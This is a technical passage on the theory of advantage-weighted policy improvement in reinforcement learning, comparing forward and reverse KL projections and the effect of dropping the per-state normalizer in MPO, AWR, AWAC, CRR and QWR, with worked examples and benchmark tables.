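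The same update appears in the theory of natural policy gradients. *On the Linear convergence of Natural Policy Gradient Algorithm* (2021) writes it as the current policy multiplied by exp(ηQ) and normalized, which is the target policy with β = 1/η. In *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019), the proof of improvement combines the lemma with the fact that log Z(s) is never negative when the exponent contains advantages. This also follows from Jensen's inequality, since advantages average to zero under the old policy and their exponentials therefore average at least 1. The paper uses the result to bound the number of iterations needed to come close to the best policy, and the bound does not grow with the number of states.

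*Linear Convergence of Entropy-Regularized Natural Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2021) proves a version of the lemma for soft values, where the rewards include an entropy bonus. The gain in each state is then exactly the expected soft advantage minus a KL penalty, which is a multiple of the KL divergence of the new policy from the old.

The guarantee compares the new policy with the policy whose advantages are in the exponent, and it requires that policy to also be the reference. AWAC and CRR use different policies for these two roles, so a round at fixed β can lower the return. The proof for CRR assumes a hard KL limit, under which a round cannot lower the return, because the current policy already meets the limit and the best policy within it is at least as good in each state.

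### What the KL limit is for

If improvement is certain at any step size, it needs some explaining why Schulman and colleagues and Peng and colleagues justify the KL limit as a way to keep the approximation accurate. Their justification applies to policies in general, including ones that do better in some states and worse in others. For such a policy, a gain predicted from the old visits can turn into a loss when the visits change. Schulman and colleagues prove that the actual return is at least the predicted return minus C times the largest KL divergence in any state, with

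C = 4εγ/(1 − γ)²

where ε is the size of the largest advantage. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, C is 39,600, so a divergence of only 0.001 subtracts about 40 from the guaranteed return. The bound shows that small enough steps are safe, but it is far too loose to choose a useful step size. Schulman and colleagues say that penalizing by C would make the steps very small, and they set a limit on the average KL divergence instead.

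For a fixed β, the exact target policy doesn't depend on the state distribution d_μ(s), because each state's optimization problem can be solved separately. The distribution does matter if β is chosen to satisfy a limit on the average divergence, since that average depends on how often each state appears. It also matters if a network can't match the target policy everywhere, because errors are then weighted by how often each state appears.

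The limit also contains the effect of errors in the advantages. Schulman and colleagues point out that, with estimated advantages and an approximate policy, some states will almost unavoidably have a negative expected advantage. If every estimate is within δ of the truth, the error in a state's expected gain is at most 2δ times the probability moved between actions. At the first junction, going from 50% to 35% moves 0.15 of the probability, so errors of up to 0.2 in the estimates can change the expected gain by at most 0.06. The actual gain there is 0.09, so it would stay positive. If the policy moved all its probability to the parcel there, the error could be as large as 0.2.

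This calculation assumes the same δ everywhere, but estimates are usually worst where data are scarce. The lemma weights states by how often the new policy visits them, and a policy that moves far from its data can spend most of its time in states where the critic had little training data. Small departures also add up over a long task, so a modest KL divergence at every step can still lead to unfamiliar states after a hundred steps.

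## Fitting a parametric policy to the ideal one

The target policy π* can give any probability to any action in any state, but a robot has to run a policy π_θ that a network can represent. In control tasks, π_θ is usually a normal distribution, and the network takes the state as input and outputs a mean for each motor, sometimes with a standard deviation. If π* has a different shape, training can only approximate it, and the proof that π* improves on the reference policy does not cover the approximation.

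### Two projections

Weighted maximum likelihood projects π* onto the set of policies the network can represent by minimizing the forward KL divergence, KL(π*‖π_θ). Maximizing the weighted log-likelihood minimizes this divergence because no other term in it depends on θ. If the policy is a normal distribution with a free mean and variance, the solution has the same mean and variance as π*.

Maximizing the penalized objective J within the parametric family is equivalent to minimizing the reverse KL, KL(π_θ‖π*). This follows from the identity J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π*), which holds for any policy, including a neural network, that takes only actions μ also takes. MPO, AWR, AWAC and CRR minimize the forward KL instead, so their fit does not maximize, within the family, the objective that defines their target.

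If the family contains π*, both divergences are zero at π*, so the two projections agree. A softmax policy, which gives each of a finite number of actions its own adjustable score, can match any target that gives every action positive probability. A normal distribution can match π* when the reference policy is normal and the Q-value is a downward-curving quadratic, as in the earlier one-dimensional example with its optimum at 3.

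The forward projection is popular because, unlike the reverse projection, it needs no model of the behaviour policy and no critic estimates for untried actions. Chan, Silva and colleagues (2021), in *Greedification Operators for Policy Optimization*, add that for a softmax policy the forward KL is a convex function of the scores, so gradient descent cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. The reverse KL is generally not convex.

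### A target policy with two peaks

Suppose a dataset contains two ways of passing an obstacle. Half of the recorded actions come from a normal distribution with mean −1 and the other half from one with mean +1, both with a standard deviation of 0.05. Every action below −0.7 earns a reward of 1, every action above 0.7 earns 0.8, and everything in between hits the obstacle and earns 0. The average reward in the data is therefore 0.90.

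At β = 0.2, the weights are e⁵ ≈ 148 for the left bump and e⁴ ≈ 55 for the right one. The target policy goes left 73% of the time, never hits the obstacle, and has a value of 0.95.

Fitting a normal distribution by weighted maximum likelihood gives a mean of −0.73 + 0.27 = −0.46 and a standard deviation of 0.89. About 51% of its actions fall in the gap, 39% to the left of it and 10% to the right, so the fitted policy is worth 0.39 + 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.47. This is slightly better than a normal distribution fitted without weights, which is worth 0.44, but only about half as good as the data.

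| Policy | Expected reward | Forward KL | Reverse KL | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.90 |
| Target policy π* | 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0.92 |
| Normal, forward projection | 0.47 | 2.3 | 79 | −15 |
| Normal on the left bump (reverse projection) | 1.00 | 215 | 0.31 | 0.86 |
| Normal on the right bump | 0.80 | 584 | 1.31 | 0.66 |

The forward projection has to cover both bumps, because leaving one out would raise the divergence into the hundreds. The reverse projection has to avoid the gap, so it fits only the better bump and gets more reward than the target policy. It still has a lower J than the data, because dropping half of the recorded behaviour subtracts 0.2 × log 2 = 0.14 from J.

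By the identity, a policy does at least as well as the data on J only if its reverse KL from π* is at most the data's, which is 0.12 here. No single normal distribution has a reverse KL below 0.31, so the improvement guarantee fails for this family. Every policy in it does worse than the data on J, even though one of them has a higher expected reward.

The last row shows a danger of the reverse projection. If gradient descent starts near the right bump, it stays there, because moving left means crossing the gap. The resulting policy has a value of 0.80, which is also lower than the value of the policy that generated the data.

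A lower temperature improves the forward fit. At β = 0.1 the fitted policy has a value of 0.55, and it outperforms the data only when β falls below about 0.045. At that temperature, a recorded action on the left gets nearly 90 times the weight of one on the right, so the fit effectively discards half of the dataset.

The result also depends on how the policy sets the variance of its normal distribution. According to *Co-Adaptation of Algorithmic and Implementational Innovations in Inference-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Furuta, Kozuno and colleagues, 2021), MPO's network outputs both the mean and the variance, AWAC learns one variance for all states, and AWR keeps the variance constant. In the example, fixing the standard deviation at 0.2 leaves the mean at −0.46 but puts 88% of the actions in the gap and lowers the value to 0.12.

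Peters and Schaal address unsafe averaging with a separate controller for each region of the state space, but this does not help when two incompatible actions are both good in the same state.

### What each gradient does with a bad action

In weighted maximum likelihood, each recorded action contributes exp(A/β) ∇log π_θ(a|s) to the gradient. When β is large compared with the advantages, exp(A/β) is close to 1 + A/β, and the average gradient splits in two:

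E_μ[exp(A/β) ∇log π_θ] ≈ E_μ[∇log π_θ] + (1/β) E_μ[A ∇log π_θ]

The first term is imitation. The second has the form of a policy gradient, the standard update that raises the probability of actions with positive advantages and lowers that of actions with negative ones. At the warehouse fork with β = 20, the approximation gives weights of 0.95 and 1.20, close to the exact values of 0.951 and 1.221. At β = 2, it gives 0.5 and 3 instead of 0.61 and 7.39, so the split is no longer accurate.

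If the fitted policy equals μ, the imitation term averages to zero and only the policy gradient is left. This happens at the start of each round of MPO, where the network begins as the reference policy. As the network moves away from μ, the imitation term starts to pull it back. AWR, AWAC and CRR start from a network that may already differ from the data, so this pull can be present from the beginning.

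The gradient of J, which leads to the reverse projection, is

∇J = E_π_θ[(A(a) − β log(π_θ(a)/μ(a))) ∇log π_θ(a)]

Here the factor in front of ∇log π_θ can be negative, so the update can make a sampled action less likely. This happens when the action has a low advantage, or when the policy already takes it much more often than μ does. In weighted maximum likelihood the factor is never negative, so training still imitates bad actions, though with a small weight.

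Suppose a recorded trip goes left at the fork, where that choice has an advantage of −1, β = 2 and the policy goes right 20% of the time. The derivative of the trip's log-probability with respect to the log-odds of going right is −0.2. Multiplying it by the trip's exponential weight of 0.61 gives a push of 0.12 towards the left. A policy gradient scaled by 1/β multiplies the derivative by −0.5 instead, which gives a push of 0.10 towards the right. The robot learns to go right under either rule, but under the exponential weights it does so only because each recorded trip to the right gives a push of 5.9 in that direction.

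That competition requires good and bad actions in the same state, or in states that the network treats alike. *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) describes how it can be missing in continuous control, where almost every recorded state is unique and so has only one action. Whatever positive weight that action has, the likelihood term is highest when the policy reproduces it. A flexible enough network could memorize every state-action pair in the dataset and end up imitating the data as if it were unweighted.

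The positive weights therefore have a drawback as well as the benefit described in the first section, because the method depends on the network's generalization to turn a low weight into a low probability.

### Comparisons of whole algorithms

SAC differs from the five methods in that it optimizes the network directly on the penalized objective, which makes it a reverse KL projection. Its reference is a uniform distribution over actions. Furuta and colleagues derive MPO, AWR, AWAC and SAC from one objective and show that the first three solve for π* and then fit a network to it by forward KL.

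Furuta and colleagues reimplemented all four algorithms in one software library and ran each ten times on six simulated locomotion tasks. SAC scored highest on Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Humanoid, MPO on Ant and AWR on Swimmer, while SAC and AWR were nearly tied on Hopper. Taken alone, these scores seem to favor the reverse projection modestly. They then changed one implementation detail at a time, and the table gives some of the resulting scores.

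| Method and change | Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC with one critic instead of the lower of two | Humanoid | 8,081 | 768 |
| SAC without a function that squashes actions into the allowed range | Humanoid | 8,081 | 108 |
| SAC with layer normalization, which rescales signals inside the network | Ant | 5,532 | 7,349 |
| MPO without layer normalization | Ant | 6,584 | 2,135 |
| MPO with a small network | Hopper | 2,136 | 430 |
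| AWR with a large network | Humanoid | 5,573 | 665 |

Most of these changes move the score by more than the gap between the methods. On Ant, adding layer normalization to SAC is enough to put it ahead of MPO, and removing it from MPO drops MPO far below SAC. Some details also suit only one family. Taking the lower of two critics' estimates was vital for SAC on four of the six tasks, but gave MPO and AWAC little or no gain on many tasks. Benchmark rankings of these algorithms are therefore weak evidence about which projection is better. The algorithms also differ in their reference policy, which stays uniform in SAC but is replaced every round in MPO.

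### Changing only the direction of the KL

Chan and colleagues changed only the divergence. Their target is proportional to exp(Q/β), which amounts to a uniform reference policy, and the same training loop reduces either the forward or the reverse KL from it. To estimate the forward gradient, they sample actions from the current policy, weight each by exp(Q/β) divided by its probability, and rescale the weights to sum to 1. Unlike AWR, this procedure uses new actions and a critic, so the results apply to the direction of the projection and not to learning from a fixed dataset. (They list MPO as a reverse-KL method. That fits its improvement step, but its network fit is weighted maximum likelihood and therefore forward KL.)

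In theory, the reverse KL is the better choice. Chan and colleagues prove that, with exact Q-values that include the entropy bonus, a new policy has at least the old one's regularized return if and only if, averaged over the states the new policy visits, its reverse KL from the target is no higher than the old policy's. Any reduction in this average is therefore enough, even if the new policy doesn't fully match the target. This extends the one-state condition from the two-bump example to sequences of decisions.

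Reducing the forward KL carries no such guarantee. Chan and colleagues construct a counterexample, and a similar one needs only two actions. With rewards of 2.2 and 0, β = 1 and a uniform reference, the target takes the good action 90% of the time. An old policy that takes the bad action once in ten billion tries has a forward KL of 1.98, because the target takes that action far more often. A new policy that takes the bad action 90% of the time has a forward KL of only 1.76, even though its expected reward is 0.22 instead of 2.2. The reverse KL rises from 0.11 to 1.76.

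The example is extreme, and fully fitting the target would have avoided the problem, but training rarely gets that far before the next update. Chan and colleagues derive a reduction in forward KL large enough to guarantee improvement, but in random problems with five actions, it was close to the largest possible reduction at many temperatures.

They also give a condition under which the two divergences cannot be far apart. If M is the largest ratio of the fitted policy's probability to the target's over all actions, the reverse KL is at most κ(M) times the forward KL, with

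κ(M) = (M log M + 1 − M)/(M − 1 − log M)

For M = 2 the factor is 1.26, and for M = 10 it is 2.1. It grows only logarithmically with M, so it becomes large only when the policy takes some actions many orders of magnitude more often than the target does. The normal distribution in the two-bump example does this, because the target's density is practically zero in the middle of the gap.

The experimental results are more mixed than the theoretical ones. The first experiment used a task with one state and a reward with two peaks, of height 1 at −0.5 and 1.5 at +0.5. The policy was a squashed normal distribution. The forward KL had one local minimum as a function of the policy's mean and standard deviation, and the reverse KL had two. As the temperature rose, the forward solution moved towards the middle sooner than the reverse solution did.

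In a second task, with two states, the policy had to accept a short-term loss to reach the better state. The reverse KL converged slightly faster, and its solutions generally earned more reward because the forward KL left more randomness in the policy. But the reverse KL sometimes ended at poor solutions. This became much more common when gradients were estimated from a few sampled actions instead of by integrating over all of them, a change that hardly affected the forward KL.

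Extra randomness can also be useful. Chan and colleagues built a maze with a nearby exit worth 1,000 and a distant one worth 100,000. Over 30 runs, policies trained with the forward KL explored more than those trained with the reverse KL and were a little less sensitive to the temperature. With discrete actions, the two behaved almost identically, as expected when a softmax can represent the target.

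On 12 standard benchmarks, Chan and colleagues found that the choice of projection made almost no difference for discrete actions and very little for continuous ones. They suspect that the Q-values in these tasks mostly have a single peak, which would let a normal distribution come close to the target. If so, these benchmarks can't show how much the choice matters for data that mix several ways of doing a task.

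### One critic, three ways to use it

Park and colleagues tested the fitting step in offline learning, where the dataset is fixed and the critic is imperfect. They first trained a value function without involving the policy, then extracted a policy from it in three ways, so that any difference in performance came from the extraction.

- AWR fits the recorded actions with weights exp(A/β).
- DDPG+BC combines a deterministic policy gradient with behaviour cloning. It maximizes the critic's value at the policy's mean action, plus a constant times the log-probability of the recorded action.
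- SfBC imitates the data without weights, samples several actions from the imitator in each state and takes the one with the highest Q-value.

Park and colleagues ran 15,488 training runs across eight environments, with two value-learning methods in each, and varied the amount of data for the critic and the policy separately. They tuned each extraction method for every setting. DDPG+BC outperformed or roughly matched AWR in 15 of the 16 combinations. The table shows average scores for one value-learning method, implicit Q-learning, which estimates the value of the best recorded actions without querying the critic on new ones.

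| Environment | AWR | DDPG+BC | SfBC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, exploratory data | 99 | 191 | 140 |
| Cheetah, exploratory data | 71 | 101 | 77 |
| Large maze, varying goals | 51 | 58 | 58 |
| Large maze, single goal | 12 | 17 | 24 |
| Kitchen manipulation | 80 | 86 | 75 |
| Hopper | 53 | 52 | 43 |
| Robot arm, camera images | 23 | 20 | 14 |

The advantage is large on exploratory data, where few recorded actions are good, and small or absent elsewhere. On the walker, AWR did poorly even at β = 0.01. In the maze with varying goals, AWR improved with more data for the policy but gained little from more data for the critic at any temperature. DDPG+BC showed the opposite pattern when the imitation term was weak, and did well with little data of either kind when the term was intermediate.

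Park and colleagues give two explanations besides the always-positive weights. First, AWR can only average recorded actions, whereas DDPG+BC can follow the critic's gradient to an action somewhat outside the data. In a plot of the walker's actions, AWR's clustered around the origin and DDPG+BC's spread out more widely. Second, AWR overfitted the smallest maze dataset at β = 0.33 because a few heavily weighted transitions dominated training.

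The comparison shows that a critic can contain much more information than weighted imitation extracts from it. It does not show that the reverse projection is better, because DDPG+BC aims at a different policy. Its imitation term penalizes KL(μ‖π), the opposite order from the penalty that defines π*. Park and colleagues advise against AWR altogether, which is reasonable for exploratory data and continuous actions, but the scores for Hopper and the robot arm do not support it as a general rule. DDPG+BC also relies on the critic's slope being right near the data, and it requires continuous actions because it follows that slope from one action to the next.

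### Richer policies

The direct way to solve the two-bump problem is to use a policy family that contains the target. A mixture of two normal distributions represents the target exactly, and weighted maximum likelihood can then recover the value of 0.95. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Policy Improvement Operators*, argue that mixtures are often needed in practice because datasets come from several policies with different levels of skill. In their experiments, mixtures worked better than a single normal distribution on such data.

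A mixture policy is harder to optimize because its log-likelihood is not concave. Li and colleagues avoid part of this difficulty by fitting the mixture to the unweighted data and then improving it with a formula. For a single one-dimensional normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ, the formula moves the action from m to m ± σ√(2 log τ), in the direction that increases the critic's estimate. The density at the new action is 1/τ of the density at the peak. With σ = 0.05 and τ = 7.4, the action moves by 0.1.

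For a mixture, Li and colleagues replace the log-density with two simpler lower bounds. One treats each component separately, which keeps the peaks distinct, while the other blends them into a single peak. Each bound yields a candidate action, and the method uses the critic's values to choose between them. It needs no gradient training of the improved policy but, unlike AWR, AWAC and CRR, it needs an explicit model of the behaviour policy. It also approximates the critic as linear around each peak, which is accurate only for small moves.

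More flexible policies, such as those that generate an action from random noise, also don't have to average incompatible actions. But the weights are still positive, and the memorization that Park and colleagues warn about becomes easier as the network becomes more expressive.

### Correcting the policy at test time

CRR leaves the fitted policy unchanged and corrects its choices during use. In each state, it samples several actions from the policy, computes exp(Q/β) for each, and picks one with probability proportional to that value. SfBC works similarly but always takes the best candidate.

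In the two-bump example, resampling largely corrects the forward projection's tendency to choose actions in the gap. These actions make up 51% of the proposals, but each has a weight of 1, compared with 148 for actions on the left and 55 for those on the right. With many proposals, the robot hits the obstacle less than 1% of the time, and the value rises from 0.47 to 0.98. With only four proposals, all four land in the gap 7% of the time, and resampling can't avoid it in those cases.

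If the network had matched π* exactly, resampling would apply the exponential a second time. This would give the target policy for half the temperature, as a second round with a moving reference does. The policy that runs on the robot is then further from the data than the target policy for the β used in training.

A more serious drawback is that resampling relies on the critic's values for actions that may be missing from the data. The example dataset has no actions in the gap, so no data constrain the critic's values there. If the critic overestimated them at 1.2, resampling would choose actions in the gap 76% of the time and the policy's value would fall to 0.23, half that of the uncorrected policy. Resampling therefore loses the protection of training only on recorded actions. It also requires one critic evaluation per proposal at every time step.

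Park and colleagues propose two other corrections. The first moves the policy's action a small step up the critic's gradient, which adds one line to the policy's inference code. The second keeps training the policy on the states it encounters during use, with the critic frozen and a KL penalty for moving away from the original policy. On eight tasks, both often beat the uncorrected policy and SfBC, in many cases by a wide margin.

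Their explanation is that a policy may fit the target well throughout the dataset and still fail because it soon reaches states the dataset does not cover. On six tasks, they compared offline-trained policies with a trained expert as the policies continued to learn through practice. The policies' errors on recorded states often stayed flat, while their errors on the states they visited fell.

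## The dropped normalizer and the limits of finite samples

The target policy has a separate normalizer Z(s) for each state. MPO keeps this normalizer by dividing the weights of the actions sampled in a state by their sum. AWR, AWAC and CRR leave it out of the training loss, which changes how much each state counts when one network has to fit them all. These three methods also have few recorded actions per state, often only one.

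### The step where Z(s) disappears

Peng and colleagues derive the target policy with its normalizer and then fit a network to it by forward KL. Averaged over the recorded states, the quantity to maximize is:

E_s[(1/Z(s)) E_{a∼μ}[exp(A(s,a)/β) log π_θ(a|s)]]

The training loss in the paper is this expression without the factor 1/Z(s). The paper gives no reason for dropping the factor, and the longer derivation in its appendix also drops it without explanation. The two expressions are not equivalent in general, because Z(s) varies between states and so cannot be factored out of the average over states.

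Maximizing the simpler expression is the same as minimizing

E_s[Z(s) KL(π*(·|s)‖π_θ(·|s))]

Dropping the normalizer Z(s) leaves the target policy in each state unchanged but multiplies that state's weight in the loss by Z(s). If the network can fit every state separately, the final result does not change, because the best fit in each state does not depend on its weight. Training can still be slower in some states, because a state with a hundredth of the weight has a gradient a hundredth as large.

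Dropping the normalizer matters when states share parameters. Suppose a robot's camera shows the same picture at two loading bays, so the network has to use one probability of turning right for both. In the data, the robot visits both bays equally often and turns right half the time at each, and β = 1. At the north bay, turning right has an advantage of +1 and turning left −1. At the south bay, turning right has an advantage of −0.1 and turning left +0.1. The target policy turns right 88% of the time at the north bay and 45% at the south bay.

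With the factor 1/Z(s), the fitted probability is the average of these, 0.67. Without it, the north bay has weight 1.54 and the south bay 1.005, and the fitted probability is 0.71. Omitting the factor happens to improve the policy here, because the choice matters more at the north bay. When the exponent contains the reference policy's advantages, β log Z(s) is the largest penalized gain available in the state, so omitting the factor gives more weight to states with more to gain. This weighting may often be useful, but it does not follow from the derivation.

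### What the baseline does

Subtracting V(s) from every action's value does not change π*, but once the loss omits Z(s), it does change how much each state counts. If the advantages are small compared with β, expanding the exponential gives

Z(s) ≈ 1 + E_μ[A]/β + E_μ[A²]/(2β²) = 1 + Var(A)/(2β²)

The middle term vanishes because advantages average zero under μ. With β = 1 and two equally common actions, advantages of ±1 give an exact Z(s) of 1.54, and advantages of ±0.1 give 1.005.

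Without a baseline, the weight is exp(Q/β), which equals exp(V/β) × exp(A/β). The state's importance becomes exp(V(s)/β) times the Z(s) above. If one state is worth 5 more than another and β = 1, the extra factor multiplies its relative importance by e⁵, or about 148. The table shows the effect on the loading bays if the south bay is worth 5 more than the north bay, perhaps because it is closer to the parcels.

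| Weight | Importance of north and south bays | Fitted probability of right | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| exp(A/β)/Z(s) | 1 and 1 | 0.67 | 0.15 |
| exp(A/β) | 1.54 and 1.005 | 0.71 | 0.19 |
| exp(Q/β), no baseline | 1.54 and 149 | 0.45 | −0.04 |

The policy in the last row is worse than the data, even though its weights come from exact Q-values. It fits the south bay, where the choice hardly matters, and ignores the north bay.

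A baseline also stops a poor action in a good state from outweighing a good action in a poor state. Suppose one action returns 6 in a state worth 5, and another returns 9 in a state worth 10. With β = 1 and no baseline, the second action gets 20 times the weight of the first. Subtracting each state's value as a baseline gives the first action 7.4 times the weight of the second.

At low temperatures the baseline no longer keeps Z(s) near 1. At AWR's β of 0.05, advantages of ±0.1 give a Z(s) of 3.8, and advantages of ±0.2 give 27. AWR's cap of 20 on each weight also limits the importance of a state to 20, but it departs from the derivation because it changes the target policy, treating all actions above the cap as equally good.

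AWAC and CRR subtract the current policy's value instead of the behaviour policy's, so the advantages of the recorded actions need not average to zero. If the recorded actions in a state are on average 2 worse than the current policy and β = 1, the state's importance is multiplied by e⁻², or about 0.14. States where the policy already outperforms the recorded actions therefore count less. This is a side effect of omitting the normalizer, though it seems reasonable because the policy has less to learn from the data in those states.

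### The baseline in AWR's ablation

Peng and colleagues tested a version of AWR that weights each action by its exponentiated return, without subtracting the value baseline. This version performed noticeably worse, and they ranked the baseline and the reuse of old data as the two most important components.

"Advantage-Weighted Regression" (AWR) attributes the baseline to its choice of objective. AWR maximizes the expected improvement over the sampling policy, whereas reward-weighted regression and relative entropy policy search maximize the expected return. The two objectives differ by the return of the sampling policy, a constant, so they have the same solution. If the loss included Z(s), the training weights would be identical with and without a baseline. The result can therefore be explained by the omission of Z(s) but not by the choice of objective.

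The effect of the omission depends on the implementation. If the ablation kept the cap of 20 and used raw returns, every action with a return above 0.15 would have the same weight. Most returns in the locomotion tasks are probably much higher, so training would be close to plain imitation of the last 25 policies.

However, *Q-Value Weighted Regression* (Kozakowski, Kaiser and colleagues, 2021) reports that AWR also normalizes the advantages in each batch by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation, a step missing from the AWR paper's description of the algorithm. If the ablation normalized returns in the same way, the cap would apply to most actions with above-average returns, and the other weights would be close to zero. The policy would then copy whatever the robot did in valuable states. Subtracting the batch mean does not prevent this, because the mean is the same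 for every state.

The second possibility fits the result better, because plain imitation would have stopped nearly all learning. A direct test would require a version that drops the baseline but restores Z(s), which the ablation did not include.

### How AWAC and CRR treat the normalizer

Nair and colleagues observe that earlier work generally dropped Z(s) without specific justification, and they offer several justifications. One is a pair of upper and lower bounds on Z(s), which they admit are generally loose. Loose bounds do not show that Z(s) is similar across states. The lower bound also falls to zero if the policy's density can come arbitrarily close to zero, as a normal distribution's does.

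Their more convincing argument is that Z(s) changes only the relative weight of states. The states in the buffer already differ from those the trained policy will visit, so preserving the buffer's exact proportions has limited value. They also expect a sufficiently expressive policy to be less sensitive to small or moderate changes in these proportions.

AWR gives this argument some support. Its derivation requires sampling states by their discounted frequency, so with γ = 0.99 a visit at step 500 should count about 1/152 as much as one at the start. Peng and colleagues sampled all visits equally and found that this also worked. This change is about as large as the factor of 148 in the baseline example, but equal sampling matches how often the robot visits each state, while omitting the baseline favours states that are already good.

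Nair and colleagues also tried dividing by an estimate of Z(s) from ten sampled actions. The table shows success rates on the simulated hand tasks after practice.

| Task | With estimated Z(s) | Without Z(s) |
|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen | 84% | 98% |
| Opening a door | 0% | 95% |
| Moving a ball | 0% | 54% |

They suggest that errors in the estimate did more harm than the correction did good, as happens when a few samples carry nearly all the weight. The size of the possible errors supports this. If the advantages in a state are normally distributed with a standard deviation equal to β, ten samples give a typical error of 41% in Z(s). At twice that standard deviation, the typical error is 230%. Most such estimates are too low, and dividing by an estimate that is far too low gives the state a huge weight.

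The experiment's formula, as printed, also averages over actions from the current policy, whereas the normalizer of AWAC's target is an average over the behaviour policy, so it would estimate the wrong quantity even with unlimited samples. The results are therefore good evidence against dividing by a noisy estimate, but weak evidence about the effect of the exact normalizer.

Srinivasan and Knottenbelt (2025), in *Behavior Preference Regression for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, draw a broader conclusion from them, citing AWAC for the finding that approximating such normalizers is technically correct but harms performance. Their loss avoids the problem by comparing two actions in the same state, so Z(s) cancels.

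Wang and colleagues say that Z(s) is hard to evaluate in CRR because they have only the dataset, and they describe subtracting V(s) as an implicit, approximate normalization of each state. When the exponent contains Q-values, the exact normalizer is the average of exp(Q/β) over the behaviour policy. This average equals exp(V_soft/β), where V_soft is the soft value of the state, so subtracting V_soft instead of V(s) from each Q-value would make the weights in every state average exactly 1.

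Subtracting the ordinary value instead leaves a factor of exp((V_soft − V)/β). At the north bay, V_soft is 0.43 higher than the behaviour policy's value, which gives the factor of 1.54 again. CRR also estimates its baseline from only four actions sampled from the current policy. At β = 1, an error of 0.5 in that estimate changes the whole state's importance by a factor of 1.65.

CRR's theoretical guarantees are proved for a version that keeps Z(s) and stores a separate policy for each state. Dropping Z(s) would make no difference in that version, so the proofs do not cover how dropping it affects a network shared across states.

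### One recorded action per state

The calculations so far assume that the data contain several actions for each state. Kozakowski and colleagues analyse the case where each recorded state appears with only one action. This is usual in continuous control, and they argue that it is also usual with camera images. Even a 32 by 32 image repeats exactly only if all 1,024 pixel values match.

With AWR, a flexible enough policy imitates the data whatever the weights are. This was proved before Park and colleagues described the problem. If the policy is Gaussian, its mean moves to the recorded action and its standard deviation shrinks to the smallest value allowed.

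With one recorded action per state, the normalizer Z(s) can be estimated from the recorded actions only by that action's own weight. Dividing by this estimate makes every weight 1, which is plain imitation even for an inflexible network. AWR, AWAC and CRR can improve on imitation with such data only because they omit Z(s). The weights then differ only between states, and these differences affect the policy only if the network treats similar states alike. The baseline is essential because it makes the weights of actions in neighbouring states comparable.

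The theorem describes an extreme case. Kozakowski and colleagues point out that it requires a network large enough, and trained for long enough, to memorize the buffer. A linear policy cannot separate very similar states, so the problem does not arise for the linear controllers in reward-weighted regression.

A game called BitFlip demonstrates the problem. The state is a row of N bits and a step counter. Each action flips one bit, earning 1 point for turning a 0 into a 1 and losing 1 point for the reverse. A game lasts five steps and starts with at least five zeros, so the best score is 5. Training had ten rounds of 1,000 steps each. AWR's scores began to fall at N = 8, where there are 1,280 states. Between N = 20 and N = 30, it struggled to flip even one zero. A simple linear policy that favors flipping bits that are 0 would solve the game at any size.

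Q-value weighted regression (QWR) addresses this by considering several actions in each recorded state. For each state, the buffer stores the action taken and the policy that chose it. During training, QWR samples new actions from that stored policy, estimates their values with a critic, and fits the new policy to all of them with exponential weights. QWR still scored well on BitFlip at N = 30, with about 5 billion states.

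With exact Q-values and data from one policy, QWR's update gives the target policy in every recorded state. The proof also drops the normalizer Z(s), which doesn't affect the result because the proof assumes the policy can fit each state separately.

Kozakowski and colleagues also compared QWR with AWR on simulated locomotion. The "average" version of QWR trains its critic to evaluate the sampling policy, as AWR does, while the default version trains it to evaluate an improved policy.

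| Task | AWR, 100,000 steps | QWR average, 100,000 steps | QWR default, 100,000 steps | AWR, 1 million steps | QWR default, 1 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | −0.4 | 1,691 | 2,323 | 2,506 | 4,511 |
| Walker | 67 | 1,052 | 1,301 | 1,668 | 4,558 |
| Hopper | 110 | 420 | 1,758 | 1,533 | 3,359 |
| Humanoid | 500 | 455 | 511 | 639 | 5,675 |

The average version is the fairer comparison with AWR, and it learned much faster on three of the four tasks. But it also replaces recorded returns with a learned Q-value, which could account for much of the gain. On Half-Cheetah, varying the number of sampled actions from 2 to 32 had only a limited effect, but this does not show what would happen with a single action.

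QWR is harder to justify for a fixed dataset, because the policy that produced the data is usually unknown. In their offline tests, Kozakowski and colleagues assumed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.4 around each recorded action. QWR matched or outperformed AWR in these tests, but it had to rely on the critic's values for nearby actions that were not in the dataset.

### Effective sample size

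Having many recorded actions per state is not enough if a few of them carry most of the weight. The effective sample size measures this:

N_eff = (Σᵢ wᵢ)² / Σᵢ wᵢ²

N_eff equals the number of records N when all weights are equal and approaches 1 when a single record dominates. A weighted average is roughly as noisy as a plain average over N_eff records. For the robot's ten visits to the warehouse fork, N_eff is 9.9 at β = 20, 3.4 at β = 2 and 2.0 at β = 0.5.

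Chatterjee and Diaconis (2018), in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*, relate the number of samples needed to the KL divergence. Importance sampling estimates averages under one distribution by weighting samples from another, as weighted maximum likelihood does with π* and μ. They show that the required number is about

exp(KL(π*‖μ))

provided that log(π*(a)/μ(a)) is usually close to its average under π*. Somewhat more samples are enough for an accurate estimate, and substantially fewer usually fail. At a divergence of 10 nats (the unit of KL when the logarithms are natural), the number is about 22,000.

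A simple case shows where the exponential comes from. If the target policy always takes an action that μ takes with probability p, the divergence is log(1/p). Its exponential is 1/p, the average number of records needed to see that action once.

The effective sample size can be a stricter test. If the advantages in a state are normally distributed, N_eff is about N exp(−2 KL(π*‖μ)) for large N. At a KL of 10 nats, an N_eff of one requires about 485 million records. N must be this large because N_eff depends on the variance of the weights, which a few extremely rare, extremely large weights can dominate.

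N_eff computed from the data can also be misleadingly high. μ takes the fourth action, which has reward 10, once in a thousand times, but the target policy takes it 89% of the time at β = 1. A sample of 100 records has a 90% chance of not containing this action. N_eff would then be about 57, even though the sample has no examples of the action that the target policy usually takes.

Z(s) is much easier to estimate when the divergence is small. MPO limits the average divergence across states to 0.1. In a state with that divergence and normally distributed advantages, 20 sampled actions give Z(s) with a typical error of about 11%. AWAC and CRR have no such limit at a fixed β, so the divergence can be much larger in some states.

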